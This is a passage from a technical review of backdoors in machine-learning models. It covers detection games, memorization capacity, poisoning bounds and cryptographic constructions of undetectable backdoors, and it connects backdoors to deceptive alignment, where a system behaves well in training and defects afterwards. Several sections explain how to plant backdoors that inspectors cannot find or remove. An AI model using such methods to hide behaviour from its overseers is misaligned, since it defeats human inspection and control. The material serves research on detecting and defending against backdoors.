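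With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001 again, each vote uses 2,000 examples, and 1,400 votes bring e^(−r/200) down to about 0.09%. The defender then flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs by mistake and misses at most 2.1% of triggers, for a win rate of about 98.5%. The procedure needs 2.8 million labelled random inputs to judge a single email, although the filter supplies all the labels.

A 98.5% win rate is less impressive in an inbox than in the game, where half the rounds involve a trigger. If one email in 10,000 is a trigger, the guarantee allows up to 100 false alarms for every trigger.

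For d = one million, the guaranteed win rate is better than guessing only when ε is below about 3 in 100 million. The attack doesn't reduce the defender to guessing until ε reaches about one in a million. In the wide range between these values, the theorem only loosely constrains the best win rate. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters would need an ε below about 3 in 100 billion. ARC also calls VC bounds for neural networks "notoriously weak". Networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require, and this defence should benefit too, since it consists of learning.

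The vote adapts the one that Hanneke and colleagues use against poisoned data. They have to divide a fixed training set, so more votes mean fewer examples for each. A run-time defender can label new inputs indefinitely, and only ε limits the size of each sample.

The relearning defence uses only random inputs and the function's outputs, while the shattered-set attack works even against a defender with full white-box access to the function. When computing time is unlimited, white-box access can therefore reduce the defender's worst-case probability of losing by at most a constant factor, which is about 30 for large d based on the two bounds.

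### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that does not relearn the function from examples. The defender picks a random function h from the neighbourhood of the given function f′ and rejects the input if h and f′ disagree on it. The probability of picking h is proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, P(h) is a weight that does not depend on f′, and m controls how strongly the choice favours functions close to f′. This is a *Boltzmann distribution*, a form borrowed from physics, where m would be the inverse of the temperature.

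Like the randomised learner of Chornomaz and colleagues, the defence works because the attacker can shift the probabilities only slightly. The functions f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so |h − f| and |h − f*| differ by at most ε for every h. This changes the exponential term by a factor of at most e^(mε). Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one can contribute the same factor again, so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2mε).

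With m = 1/ε, the total is e², or about 7.4. So if a function picked from around f has a 0.1% chance of being wrong about a particular input, one picked from around f* has at most a 0.74% chance, even though the attacker chose f* with that input in mind.

It remains to bound how often functions picked from around f are wrong on a random input. For suitable weights P, their average error is at most of order (d/m)·log(m/d). One way to get such weights is to draw m random inputs, choose at random among all the labellings that the class can give them, and take any function that produces the chosen labelling. The VC dimension d limits the number of these labellings. With d = 10 and m = 10,000, a class can produce at most about 10^34 of the 2^10,000 conceivable labellings, so the correct one is chosen with probability at least about 10^-34, rather than 2^-10,000.

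Setting m = 1/ε gives a probability of losing of order dε·log(1/(dε)). With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the logarithm is about 7. The logarithm appears because even wrong functions keep some weight in the distribution. A function that disagrees with f on a fraction 1/m of inputs keeps 37% of its original weight. Christiano and colleagues compare this to learning from m examples with noisy labels, and show that for some classes this method of proof cannot avoid the logarithm.

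In return, the defender can check how well the method works on the function at hand by measuring the average disagreement between f′ and the functions around it. With ε = 0.0001 and m = 1,000, an average disagreement of 0.1% would keep the probability of losing below 0.2%. This calculation does not involve d, so a network with a very large VC dimension could pass the check if the weights P favour functions that behave much like it. The VC bound covers the worst function in the class, and the attacker's f may be far from the worst.

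The method needs only one random function for each decision, whereas relearning needs many. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating this function by adding random noise to a network's weights, which would avoid training from scratch. They consider this approach more promising than relearning for catching real backdoors, but report no experiments.

### From the game to poisoned models

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes data poisoning as the classic way to plant a backdoor. The game's guarantee covers a poisoned model if the model belongs to the class and differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and if the trigger is drawn as in the game.

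The company that bought the filter may not know ε. If the filter made no errors on 30,000 fresh emails with clean labels, the company could be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.0001. But with that many clean labels, it would no longer need the defence. For d = 10, the one-inclusion rule could learn directly from those emails and predict the correct label of a random trigger with an error of at most 0.03%. The game's guarantee is more useful to a defender who has few clean labels but has another reason to believe that ε is small.

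ARC offers one such reason for models produced by ordinary training. If the training set has about d examples and ε is much larger than 1/d, f and f* disagree on many of them, and training should remove the unwanted behaviour. This argument works for a function fixed before the data are drawn, but training selects a function after seeing the data, and a class of VC dimension d can contain functions that fit d examples perfectly and still err on a large share of other inputs.

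The attack on shattered points also works through poisoning if the attacker knows the trigger in advance. It is then essentially the overwriting attack behind the dη lower bound, and a poisoning rate slightly above ε is enough to relabel every copy of the trigger. The game's impossibility result for polynomial-time defenders may not apply to poisoning because, as Kaneko objects, a poisoning attacker never chooses the function directly.

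The random trigger is a more serious restriction. Christiano and colleagues meant the game as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well in training but stops cooperating when cues suggest that training is over. ARC acknowledges that such a system would not misbehave on random inputs, because its own reasoning would determine when it did. Relearning could also reproduce the problem, because a similar learning process caused it. ARC therefore proposes other ways to limit the attacker. One would let the attacker choose any trigger that passes a test that takes a lot of computation, and another would let the defender see the attacker's computations.

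The same restriction matters for ordinary backdoors. Suppose one ordinary email in a million contains the invisible pixel. A random trigger then contains it with the same probability, so a defender who misses every email with the pixel can still win almost every game. If the pixel never occurs in ordinary email, it never comes up in the game. The theorem then guarantees no more about emails with the pixel than the 42dη bound does, even though a spammer can put the pixel in every email he sends.

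## The case that unused capacity matters, not total capacity

Manoj and Blum study marks that never occur in ordinary email. In their analysis, whether such a mark can become a trigger depends less on the size of the hypothesis class than on how much of its capacity the task leaves unused. A class with a huge VC dimension may be unable to fit a backdoor on one distribution of inputs, while a class with VC dimension 3 can fit one on a different distribution.

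### What counts as a successful attack

The spammer adds his mark with a *patch function*, which turns an ordinary email into a marked version with the same correct label. The mark may be conspicuous. He applies the function to random spam emails and adds the marked versions to the training set as "not spam". The learner outputs a function with the lowest training error in the class. If several functions tie, it may output any of them.

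The attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's function lets through at least a fraction 1 − α of marked spam. Manoj and Blum also require that some function in the class fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error, and that the attack work however many clean examples the learner has. The clean data are realizable, so a learner with a large clean sample also ends up with a filter that handles ordinary email well.

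### The same class with and without room

Half-planes, for example, have d = 3. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the correct label is the sign of x₁, the horizontal coordinate.

First, let all clean points lie on the horizontal axis, between −1 and 1. The attacker takes points with negative x₁, moves them up by 2 and labels them +1. The correct label depends only on x₁, so the move does not change it. The function sign(x₁ + x₂) classifies every clean point correctly, because x₂ is 0 there, and outputs +1 on every moved point, because x₁ + 2 is at least 1. (With a shift of 0.5, the attacker would need a flatter boundary, such as the one given by sign(x₁ + 3x₂).) More clean points would not help, because they fix only where the boundary crosses the axis, and the attacker's points fix its slope.

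Now let the clean points fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A tilted boundary misclassifies two thin wedges of the disc, and with enough clean data some points will fall in them. The only half-plane that fits the whole disc is the correct one, which labels marked points −1. No half-plane fits both the clean and the poisoned points, so the attack fails.

The VC dimension is 3 in both cases. Manoj and Blum use boundaries that pass through the origin, which lowers the VC dimension to 2 but changes neither outcome.

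### Memorization capacity

*Memorization capacity* measures this spare freedom. For a given correct function h* and distribution of ordinary inputs, it is the largest number k of non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs that the class can memorize on top of h*. The class memorizes these sets if, for each of the 2^k ways to give every set a single label, some function in the class produces those labels and still agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The capacity is 1 when the clean points lie on the axis and 0 when they fill the disc.

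The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension d, because one point from each of the k sets gives k points that the class shatters. Half-spaces through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d, and Manoj and Blum show that their capacity is at least d − s if the clean data occupy only s of those dimensions and a gap separates the two labels. With 10,000 features and such data occupying 100 dimensions, an attacker could plant 9,900 separate backdoors at once, one for each unused direction. The capacity can also be much smaller than d. It is zero, however large d is, if the data cover a convex region without gaps and no inputs exist outside that region.

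A spam filter that adds up a weight for each word and character works like the points on the axis. If a particular unusual character never appears in ordinary emails, the clean data do not constrain its weight. Suppose the filter gives ordinary emails scores between −R and R. Giving that character a weight of 2R towards "not spam" then lets through every email marked with it and changes no other decision.

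The capacity can be positive even when clean data cover every possible input. For example, the class of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch label at most 20 times has d = 21. If the clean points are spread evenly and the correct function switches 4 times, 16 switches are unused. Reversing the label of one isolated point uses two switches, so the class can memorize at least eight points, each with probability zero. If the correct function needs all 20 switches, Manoj and Blum's lower bound falls to zero, although d is still 21. The cut-off with one exception has a capacity of 1 when scores vary continuously, because any single score has probability zero.

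VC dimension still describes the worst case, because it is within 2 of the largest memorization capacity that any distribution can leave. A class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d points. If a distribution puts all its probability on two of them, with opposite labels, the other d − 2 points never occur. The class can label those points in every way, so the capacity is at least d − 2.

### The two theorems and the gap between them

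A backdoor attacker can use only sets made by applying a single patch to every input whose correct label is not the target. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if the hypothesis class can memorize at least one such set, and that no attack meets their conditions if the class can memorize none.

The first half follows from the definition. If the class can memorize the marked spam, it contains a function that agrees with h* on ordinary email and labels all marked spam "not spam". That function fits the poisoned training set perfectly.

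For the second half, suppose an attack works at every error tolerance, however small. If marked spam made up a positive share of ordinary email, a filter that let nearly all of it through would have a clean error of about that share, which would exceed a small enough tolerance. Marked spam must therefore have probability zero. The class can then give marked spam either label and still agree with h* on ordinary email, so the capacity of the class is at least 1.

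The words "at every error tolerance" matter because a real attacker may accept a little damage to clean accuracy. In the disc example, where the capacity is zero, suppose the attacker moves points up by 1,000 instead of 2. The function sign(x₁ + 0.002x₂), whose boundary is slightly tilted, gives every marked point the label +1 and errs on only 0.06% of the disc. With a million clean points, it makes about 640 training errors. The correct function makes one error for each marked point, so if the attacker has added 1,000 of them, the learner picks the tilted function. With 100 million clean points, the tilted function makes about 64,000 errors, and the learner picks the correct one. When there is no spare capacity, the share of the training set that the attacker needs depends on how far the mark moves the points.

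Having no unused capacity does not protect against an attacker with a known, unmarked target. In the proof of the dη lower bound, all d shattered points occur in ordinary data. If no other inputs exist, the unused capacity is zero, but the attacker can still force an error of order dη.

### Why a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough

Suppose the clean points lie on the axis again and the attacker adds 99 marked points at height 2. A boundary that fits the training set must put all 99 on the +1 side, along with every other marked point to the right of the leftmost of them. A new marked point is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the left-to-right order, so on average the attack fails on at most 1% of new marked points. This bound doesn't depend on the number of clean points. It is the same with 10,000 clean points, where the 99 marked points are about 1% of the training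 set, as with ten million, where they are about 0.001%.

The general proof applies the PAC bound twice. The learner's function fits the clean sample perfectly, so it does well on ordinary email, and it fits the marked sample perfectly, so it gives most new marked spam the spammer's label. Manoj and Blum put the number of marked examples that the attacker needs at order

(d + log(1/δ)) / α.

For a learner that may output any hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly, the standard bound multiplies d by an extra factor of log(1/α). With or without this factor, the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the size of the clean sample, so the poisoned share of the data can shrink towards zero as the clean sample grows.

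When d is larger, the attacker needs more marked examples for this guarantee to hold. A rich class lets the learner fit marked examples without learning the mark, for instance by treating each as an isolated exception, and the attacker needs more examples to rule that out. But the bound only shows how many examples are sufficient, so it does not prove that richer classes are harder to attack.

The attacker may not need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. Suppose the data occupy s of d dimensions and every clean input lies at least γ from the correct boundary. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works as a trigger with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². A random trigger of length 1 has a component of only about √(s/d) inside the s dimensions, which is 0.01 when s = 100 and d = 1,000,000. If γ is well above that, the trigger cannot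 push an input across the correct boundary, and almost all of its length lies in directions that the clean data do not constrain.

### When the defender knows which marks are possible

These attacks rely on a learner that accepts any perfect fit. Manoj and Blum also consider a stricter learner, which accepts a half-space only if every training point lies on the correct side and at least γ from the boundary. Suppose the mark moves an input by at most γ. With enough clean and marked examples, an acceptable half-space would have to separate some spam email from its own marked copy and keep both at least γ from the boundary. The two would then be at least 2γ apart, which is impossible. The learner therefore finds no acceptable half-space, which reveals the attack. The number of examples needed depends on γ and the size of the inputs, not on d. The class still contains all half-spaces, but the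 margin requirement keeps the learner from using the spare capacity. An attack whose mark is much longer than 2γ can still succeed.

*Adversarial training* extends the idea to other classes. The defender must know which patches are permitted, meaning those that leave the correct label unchanged. A function's *robust loss* is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong under at least one permitted patch. The learner minimises this loss instead of the ordinary training error. If the lowest loss is small, the learner outputs the function that achieves it. Otherwise it rejects the training set as corrupted.

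Suppose the clean points lie on the axis, 5% of the training points are marked, and the permitted patches are vertical shifts of up to 2. The backdoored function sign(x₁ + x₂) misclassifies every clean point under some shift. The correct function sign(x₁) misclassifies only the marked points, so its robust loss is 5%. No half-plane that classifies the clean points correctly has a lower loss, because moving a marked point back down by 2 returns it to the axis, where its label is wrong. If the expected loss was near zero, a loss of 5% therefore shows that something is wrong. If only 0.1% of the points were marked, the loss might go unnoticed, but the learner would output a function close to sign(x₁), which resists the trigger anyway.

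The guarantee requires the VC dimension of the robust loss to be finite, but it can be infinite even when d is finite. For half-spaces and the usual kinds of small additive marks, it is at most d + 1. Minimising the robust loss can also take too much computation. Manoj and Blum tried the method with neural networks on MNIST, using small changes to pixels as the permitted patches. The robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, and the networks with a low robust training loss also had a low robust loss on new images.

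They also prove that, for a defender who knows the permitted patches, training a robust model is nearly equivalent to filtering the poisoned examples out of the training set. In one direction, once a filter has removed enough poisoned examples and kept nearly all the clean ones, adversarial training on the rest produces a robust model. This works when up to a third of the training set is poisoned.

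For the other direction, the defender splits the training set at random into two halves, trains a robust model on each, and deletes every example whose label disagrees with the prediction of the model trained on the other half. A robust model labels marked spam correctly, which contradicts its training label, so the defender deletes it. With 10,000 clean emails, half of them spam, 1,000 marked emails and a robust error of 1%, the defender would lose about 100 clean emails and miss at most about 20 marked ones. This direction requires that at most one sixth of the training set is poisoned and that the robust learner tolerates twice the actual poisoned share.

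Many practical defences filter the data. Manoj and Blum's result means that, under their assumptions, a defender loses little by concentrating on filtering. The equivalence concerns what is possible with enough data. It extends to efficient algorithms only where the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with half-spaces and suitable marks.

### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender must make further assumptions to tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. They treated a backdoor as a strong spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it.

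Suppose a learner receives many points on the axis and a few at height 2, and every point at height 2 is labelled +1. Those few points could be poisoned examples, if the correct label is sign(x₁), or honest examples, if it is sign(x₁ + x₂). The training set is the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only the training set must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one.

This doesn't contradict Manoj and Blum, because their defender starts with the extra assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues require, in the form of a list of permitted patches. The list includes the upward shift by 2, which changes correct labels in the second world, so the list rules that world out. But real owners seldom have such a list. An odd character in 500 legitimate emails could be a spammer's trigger or part of a newsletter's template, and the owner needs information from outside the training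 set to tell which.

### Triggers that a network learns to detect

In Manoj and Blum's framework, a hypothesis class either has room for a given trigger or does not. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a small share of the data. The clean data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each label. The attacker shifts some points from one cloud in a fixed direction and gives them the other cloud's label. The length of the shift is the trigger's strength.

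They compare a linear classifier with the same classifier plus one extra unit, which squares the input's component along a chosen direction. The linear classifier represents networks whose internal features barely change in training, and the one with the extra unit represents networks that learn features. Both minimise the average squared error over an unlimited supply of data. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to

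- η^(−1/2) for the linear classifier
- η^(−1/4) with the extra unit.

An attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger against the other classifier.

The difference comes from how each model responds to the shift. Poisoning tilts the linear classifier in proportion to η times the strength. A triggered input is shifted by the strength again, so its score changes in proportion to η times the square of the strength. The extra unit's weight also grows with η times the square of the strength, but the unit squares a triggered input's shift, so its effect grows with η times the fourth power of the strength. In both models, clean accuracy changes only by order η², and the maximum success rate is the same, about 98.5% when clean accuracy is 93%.

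The proof assumes that the extra unit points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was 64% to 95% of the maximum. Their main experiments used synthetic data and pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For the image datasets, they used 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian clouds with the same means and covariances as the images, instead of poisoning the images themselves. The measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On the synthetic data, with 1% of one class poisoned and a strength of 5, the attack worked on 70% of triggered inputs with the extra unit and 33% without it. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases.

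On MNIST the reported gap is much larger, at 97% against 15% for a strength of 1. But the extra unit's response to the trigger may not explain the whole gap, because clean accuracy was also higher with the unit (97%) than without it (85%), and the theory predicts no difference. In a separate test, neural networks that learned features needed weaker triggers than the same networks with frozen features, at every share of poisoned data.

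These results don't prove anything about overparameterization (having more parameters than the task requires), because the formulas don't depend directly on the number of input dimensions and the theory doesn't vary the size of the model. The comparison suggests that VC dimension is a poor guide, since the extra unit, with its direction fixed, raises d by only 1, from 785 to 786 for MNIST images, but changes the exponent. A network that can choose the direction has a richer hypothesis class, but the trained model still uses only one such unit.

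The result partly supports the case for unused capacity. Training on clean data leaves the extra unit's weight at exactly zero, and poisoning makes it non-zero, so the attack uses capacity that the task left idle. But Gaussian clouds fill the whole space, as the disc's points filled the area around the boundary, so no function in either class can change its answer on triggered inputs without also changing some ordinary answers. The memorization capacity is therefore zero, yet both models are open to attack. A better measure for such cases would be how much clean error the learner must accept to give triggered inputs the attacker's label. Christiano and colleagues allow for this error with the disagreement rate ε, which Manoj and Blum in effect set to zero.

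Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism behind experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. But their formula doesn't give a constant number. For a trigger of fixed strength, success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. With 10,000 times as much clean data, the attacker would need 10,000 times as many poisoned examples or a trigger ten times stronger. Manoj and Blum's theorem does give a constant number with an unchanged trigger, for marks that the clean data leave unconstrained.

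## The case that rich classes can hide a backdoor from inspection

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can test the finished model on past applications, and the contract may even let it read every weight. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, in at least some kinds of model, a dishonest firm can still plant a backdoor that the bank has no practical way of finding. The firm could then sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get the loan approved. The 2022 results concern whether someone who holds the finished model can detect a backdoor, while Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity measures whether a class has room for one.

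### What the inspector has to decide

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparison with an honest training procedure. The firm runs either that procedure or a dishonest one, which also produces a secret key. With the key, the firm can turn an input into a trigger by changing it slightly. The inspector receives one finished model, without any suspicious application, and has to decide which procedure produced it.

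The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector flags backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones, meaning that as the firm uses longer keys, the difference in rates must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. A backdoored model must therefore be as accurate as a clean one, or an ordinary accuracy test would expose it. A *black-box undetectable* backdoor withstands inspectors with black-box access, and a *white-box undetectable* one also withstands those with white-box access.

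### A backdoor that needs a signature

A crude backdoor would approve any loan application whose low-order digits contain a password, and otherwise answer as the clean model would. A bank that can only query the model will almost never enter a long password by chance. But a bank that reads the model will find the password, and an applicant who has bought one doctored application can copy the password into another.

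Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a *digital signature*. The firm generates two matching keys. It keeps the signing key secret and uses it to turn any message into a short string, the signature. The verification key lets anyone check that a signature belongs to a message but doesn't help them produce one. In a secure scheme, no efficient forger can sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already assumes that they do.

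The backdoored model treats part of each application as a message, one bit as the answer the applicant wants, and some low-order digits as a signature. If the signature is valid for that message and answer, the model outputs that answer. Otherwise it outputs what the clean model would. With 512-bit signatures, the firm has to change at most 513 bits of an application to trigger the backdoor.

The two models differ only on applications that carry a valid signature. Finding such an application by querying the model would require forging a signature, so an efficient inspector almost never finds one, and the backdoor is black-box undetectable. Reading the model doesn't help the inspector find a trigger either, because the model contains only the verification key, and only the firm can produce valid signatures. But the inspector can see that the model checks signatures, which no honestly trained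 loan model does. An applicant who buys one trigger cannot make another, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*.

The construction works for any model, and the firm doesn't need the training data. The bank might hope to destroy the backdoor by training the model a little further, but the firm can prevent this too. It delivers three copies of the network with a final unit that takes their majority vote. Changing any single weight in a copy affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight alone. It finds no effect and leaves the whole network as it was. (A bank that noticed its training had changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.)

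### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

To fool a bank that reads the weights, the backdoored model has to look like an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for *random Fourier features*, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. For each feature, the method draws a random vector g and a random offset b, and computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

on an input x, where g·x is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Training leaves the features alone and only finds a weight for each. The sign of the weighted sum is the decision.

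The dishonest firm changes only how it draws the vectors g. It picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, a feature with g·x + b = 0.1 has the value 0.81. If g·k = 2.5, adding k changes it to −0.81. The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, which reverses the decision unless the sum was very close to zero.

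The vectors g now lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to k. Anyone who knows k can easily see the layers, but to everyone else the vectors look like ordinary draws from a Gaussian distribution, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points, given only a set of long, slanting steps that generate the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient inspection method that could tell the two kinds of model apart would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice.

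The inspector in this theorem sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed method on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers. Even if the bank demanded proof that the firm had followed the method, it could still receive a backdoored model, unless it also supplied the random numbers or checked how the firm generated them.

This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. It is also hidden only from efficient inspectors, since with unlimited computing time the bank could try every candidate for k and look for the layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add a more damaging objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An attacker doesn't need k to fool the model, because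 someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial changes to the inputs than k provides.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a white-box construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that has few non-zero coordinates. Finding that direction is a case of *sparse principal component analysis*, which nobody knows how to do efficiently when the extra variation is weak. The proof relies on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

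### Hiding the signature check by obfuscation

The signature backdoor would be white-box undetectable if the firm could make the check unreadable. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* makes this precise by requiring that if two programs of the same size produce the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have candidate constructions based on well-studied assumptions.

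This guarantee doesn't apply directly to a clean and a backdoored model, because they produce different outputs on triggers. A standard cryptographic argument solves this with a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a longer string, say 256 bits, that looks random. The firm adds a rule to the clean model that activates the backdoor only if the input contains a seed that produces a particular string τ. If the firm picks τ at random, the chance that some seed produces it is at most one in 2^128. The rule can then almost certainly never be triggered, so the models with and without it behave identically and their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. If the firm instead picks a seed and sets τ to its output, no efficient observer can tell this τ from a random one, but the firm holds a seed that activates the backdoor. The rule can also require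 a valid signature, which stops a customer from reusing the seed.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) prove that neural networks can have white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoors if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The inspector sees the full description of the finished network, while the firm controls the program that it obfuscates. The honest firm may use any training method, but it must then convert the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network.

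The result depends heavily on that last condition. Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that obfuscation alone could give white-box undetectability, since an obfuscated model looks nothing like an ordinary trained one. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring clean models to be obfuscated too. They argue that firms have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But the theorem doesn't cover a bank that refuses to accept obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the construction is far from practical and that its clean models are contrived. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and extend them to language models by assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

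### A backdoor that unlimited computation cannot reveal

An inspector with unlimited computing time could defeat all of these backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues construct one that survives such an inspector, in networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix, which compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m and stays fixed during training.
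- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they never stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The key is a vector z, with every entry 1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. The firm can therefore add z to any input to get a different input with nearly the same output. This is less powerful than choosing the output, but an applicant might use it to alter a successful application while barely changing its score.

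Clean networks have such vectors too. With n = 100 and m = 10, the product of a typical vector of 1s and −1s with a row of the matrix is about 10 in size. But there are 2^100 of these vectors, or about 10^30, and on average about a thousand of them have products smaller than 0.025 in size with all ten rows. An honest firm doesn't know any of them. The dishonest firm picks z first and then draws each row from the Gaussian vectors whose product with z is tiny.

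This procedure favours matrices for which many such vectors exist. But when m is much smaller than n, almost all matrices have close to the average number, so the honest and dishonest procedures produce nearly the same distribution. An inspector with unlimited time could find z by trying every vector of 1s and −1s, but this would not prove that the network has a backdoor, because the same search would find similar vectors in a clean network.

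Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test of any kind can flag backdoored networks more often than clean ones by more than order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is small but does not meet the strict definition above, and a simple test that sums the squares of the weights comes close to it. Forcing a row's product with z towards zero lowers that row's sum by about 1 on average. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the average total for the matrix falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 1,400. An inspector who guessed from this total would be right about 51.4% of the time instead of 50%.

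The limit on detection needs no cryptographic assumption. One is needed only to show that nobody else can find equally close pairs of inputs. The assumption is that, given a random Gaussian matrix with m rows and a number of columns polynomial in m, no efficient algorithm can find a non-zero vector of bounded integers whose product with every row is below 1/m^c, for any constant c above zero. This follows if lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

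The firm's pairs are then closer together in the output than any pair anyone else can find, by a factor of order 2^(n/m) divided by a term that depends on n, m and the later layers. Leaving out constants, the firm's advantage would exceed 10^200 for a network with a million inputs, m = 1,000 and 32 well-behaved layers, while no test could gain more than about 8 percentage points.

The experiments do not test this statistical guarantee. In one, with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector gave an output of length 1.6 × 10^-10, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. But a clean matrix of that size almost certainly has no vector that gives such a small output, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor. A planted vector within the guarantee would give an output of a few hundredths, about what the best algorithm found without a key. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge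 that statistical undetectability fails for outputs much smaller than this, and suggest that efficient inspectors may still be unable to detect the backdoor.

Their proof of concept is a network that turns Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, from which a linear classifier identifies the item with about 89% accuracy. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8, too small for the theorem to guarantee a useful backdoor. They didn't train the network to classify the pictures directly because reducing hundreds of numbers to ten scores would break the bi-Lipschitz condition, as it does in most ordinary classifiers.

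### ResNet and vision transformers

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, adapt the ReLU construction to two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). They add a layer just before the output and train the network normally. They then stretch the layer's weights along a direction that separates the network's internal representations of two classes, such as ships and trucks. Finally, they merge the layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the original architecture. The trigger is a faint pattern that they optimise to push an image of one class along this direction towards the other.

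They tested 16 attacks on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Averaged over the eight attacks on each architecture, the trigger worked on 92% of images for the backdoored ResNet18 and 94% for the ViT. But the same triggers worked on 49% and 58% of images when the network was clean. Much of the success therefore comes from the ordinary fragility of image classifiers. The table shows seven of the attacks. The clipping column gives the trigger's success on the backdoored network after clipping, a defence that limits the size of the largest weights.

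| Network | Attack | Trigger success, clean network | Trigger success, backdoored network | After clipping | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Blood cells, basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 73% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 89% | 94% → 89% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 92% | 94% → 91% |
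| ResNet18 | Tissue, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 35% | 93% → 87% |
| ViT | Blood cells, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 92% | 99% → 99% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% → 94% |
| ViT | Tissue, lymphocytes to debris | 28% | 87% | 87% | 94% → 91% |

Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tried neutralises the backdoor without making the network unusable. Neural Cleanse, which is designed to reconstruct the trigger, missed all 16 backdoors. But clipping reduced the attack's success rate on lymphocyte images in ResNet18 to 35%, close to the 27% that the trigger achieves on a clean network.

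Eggen and colleagues conjecture that under some settings, though they don't know which, no practical test can tell with useful reliability that the weights are not clean. They assume the inspector sees one set of weights, may know how strongly the firm stretched them and can estimate the direction, but has no clean network for comparison and cannot train one. Their proof for the idealised case doesn't carry over, because it needs random weights and a random direction, while training shapes both in a real network.

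The lack of a clean reference matters most for ResNet18, whose accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as 9 percentage points in one attack, compared with at most 3 points for the ViT. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect, perhaps from published results on the same dataset, might notice the drop in ResNet18.

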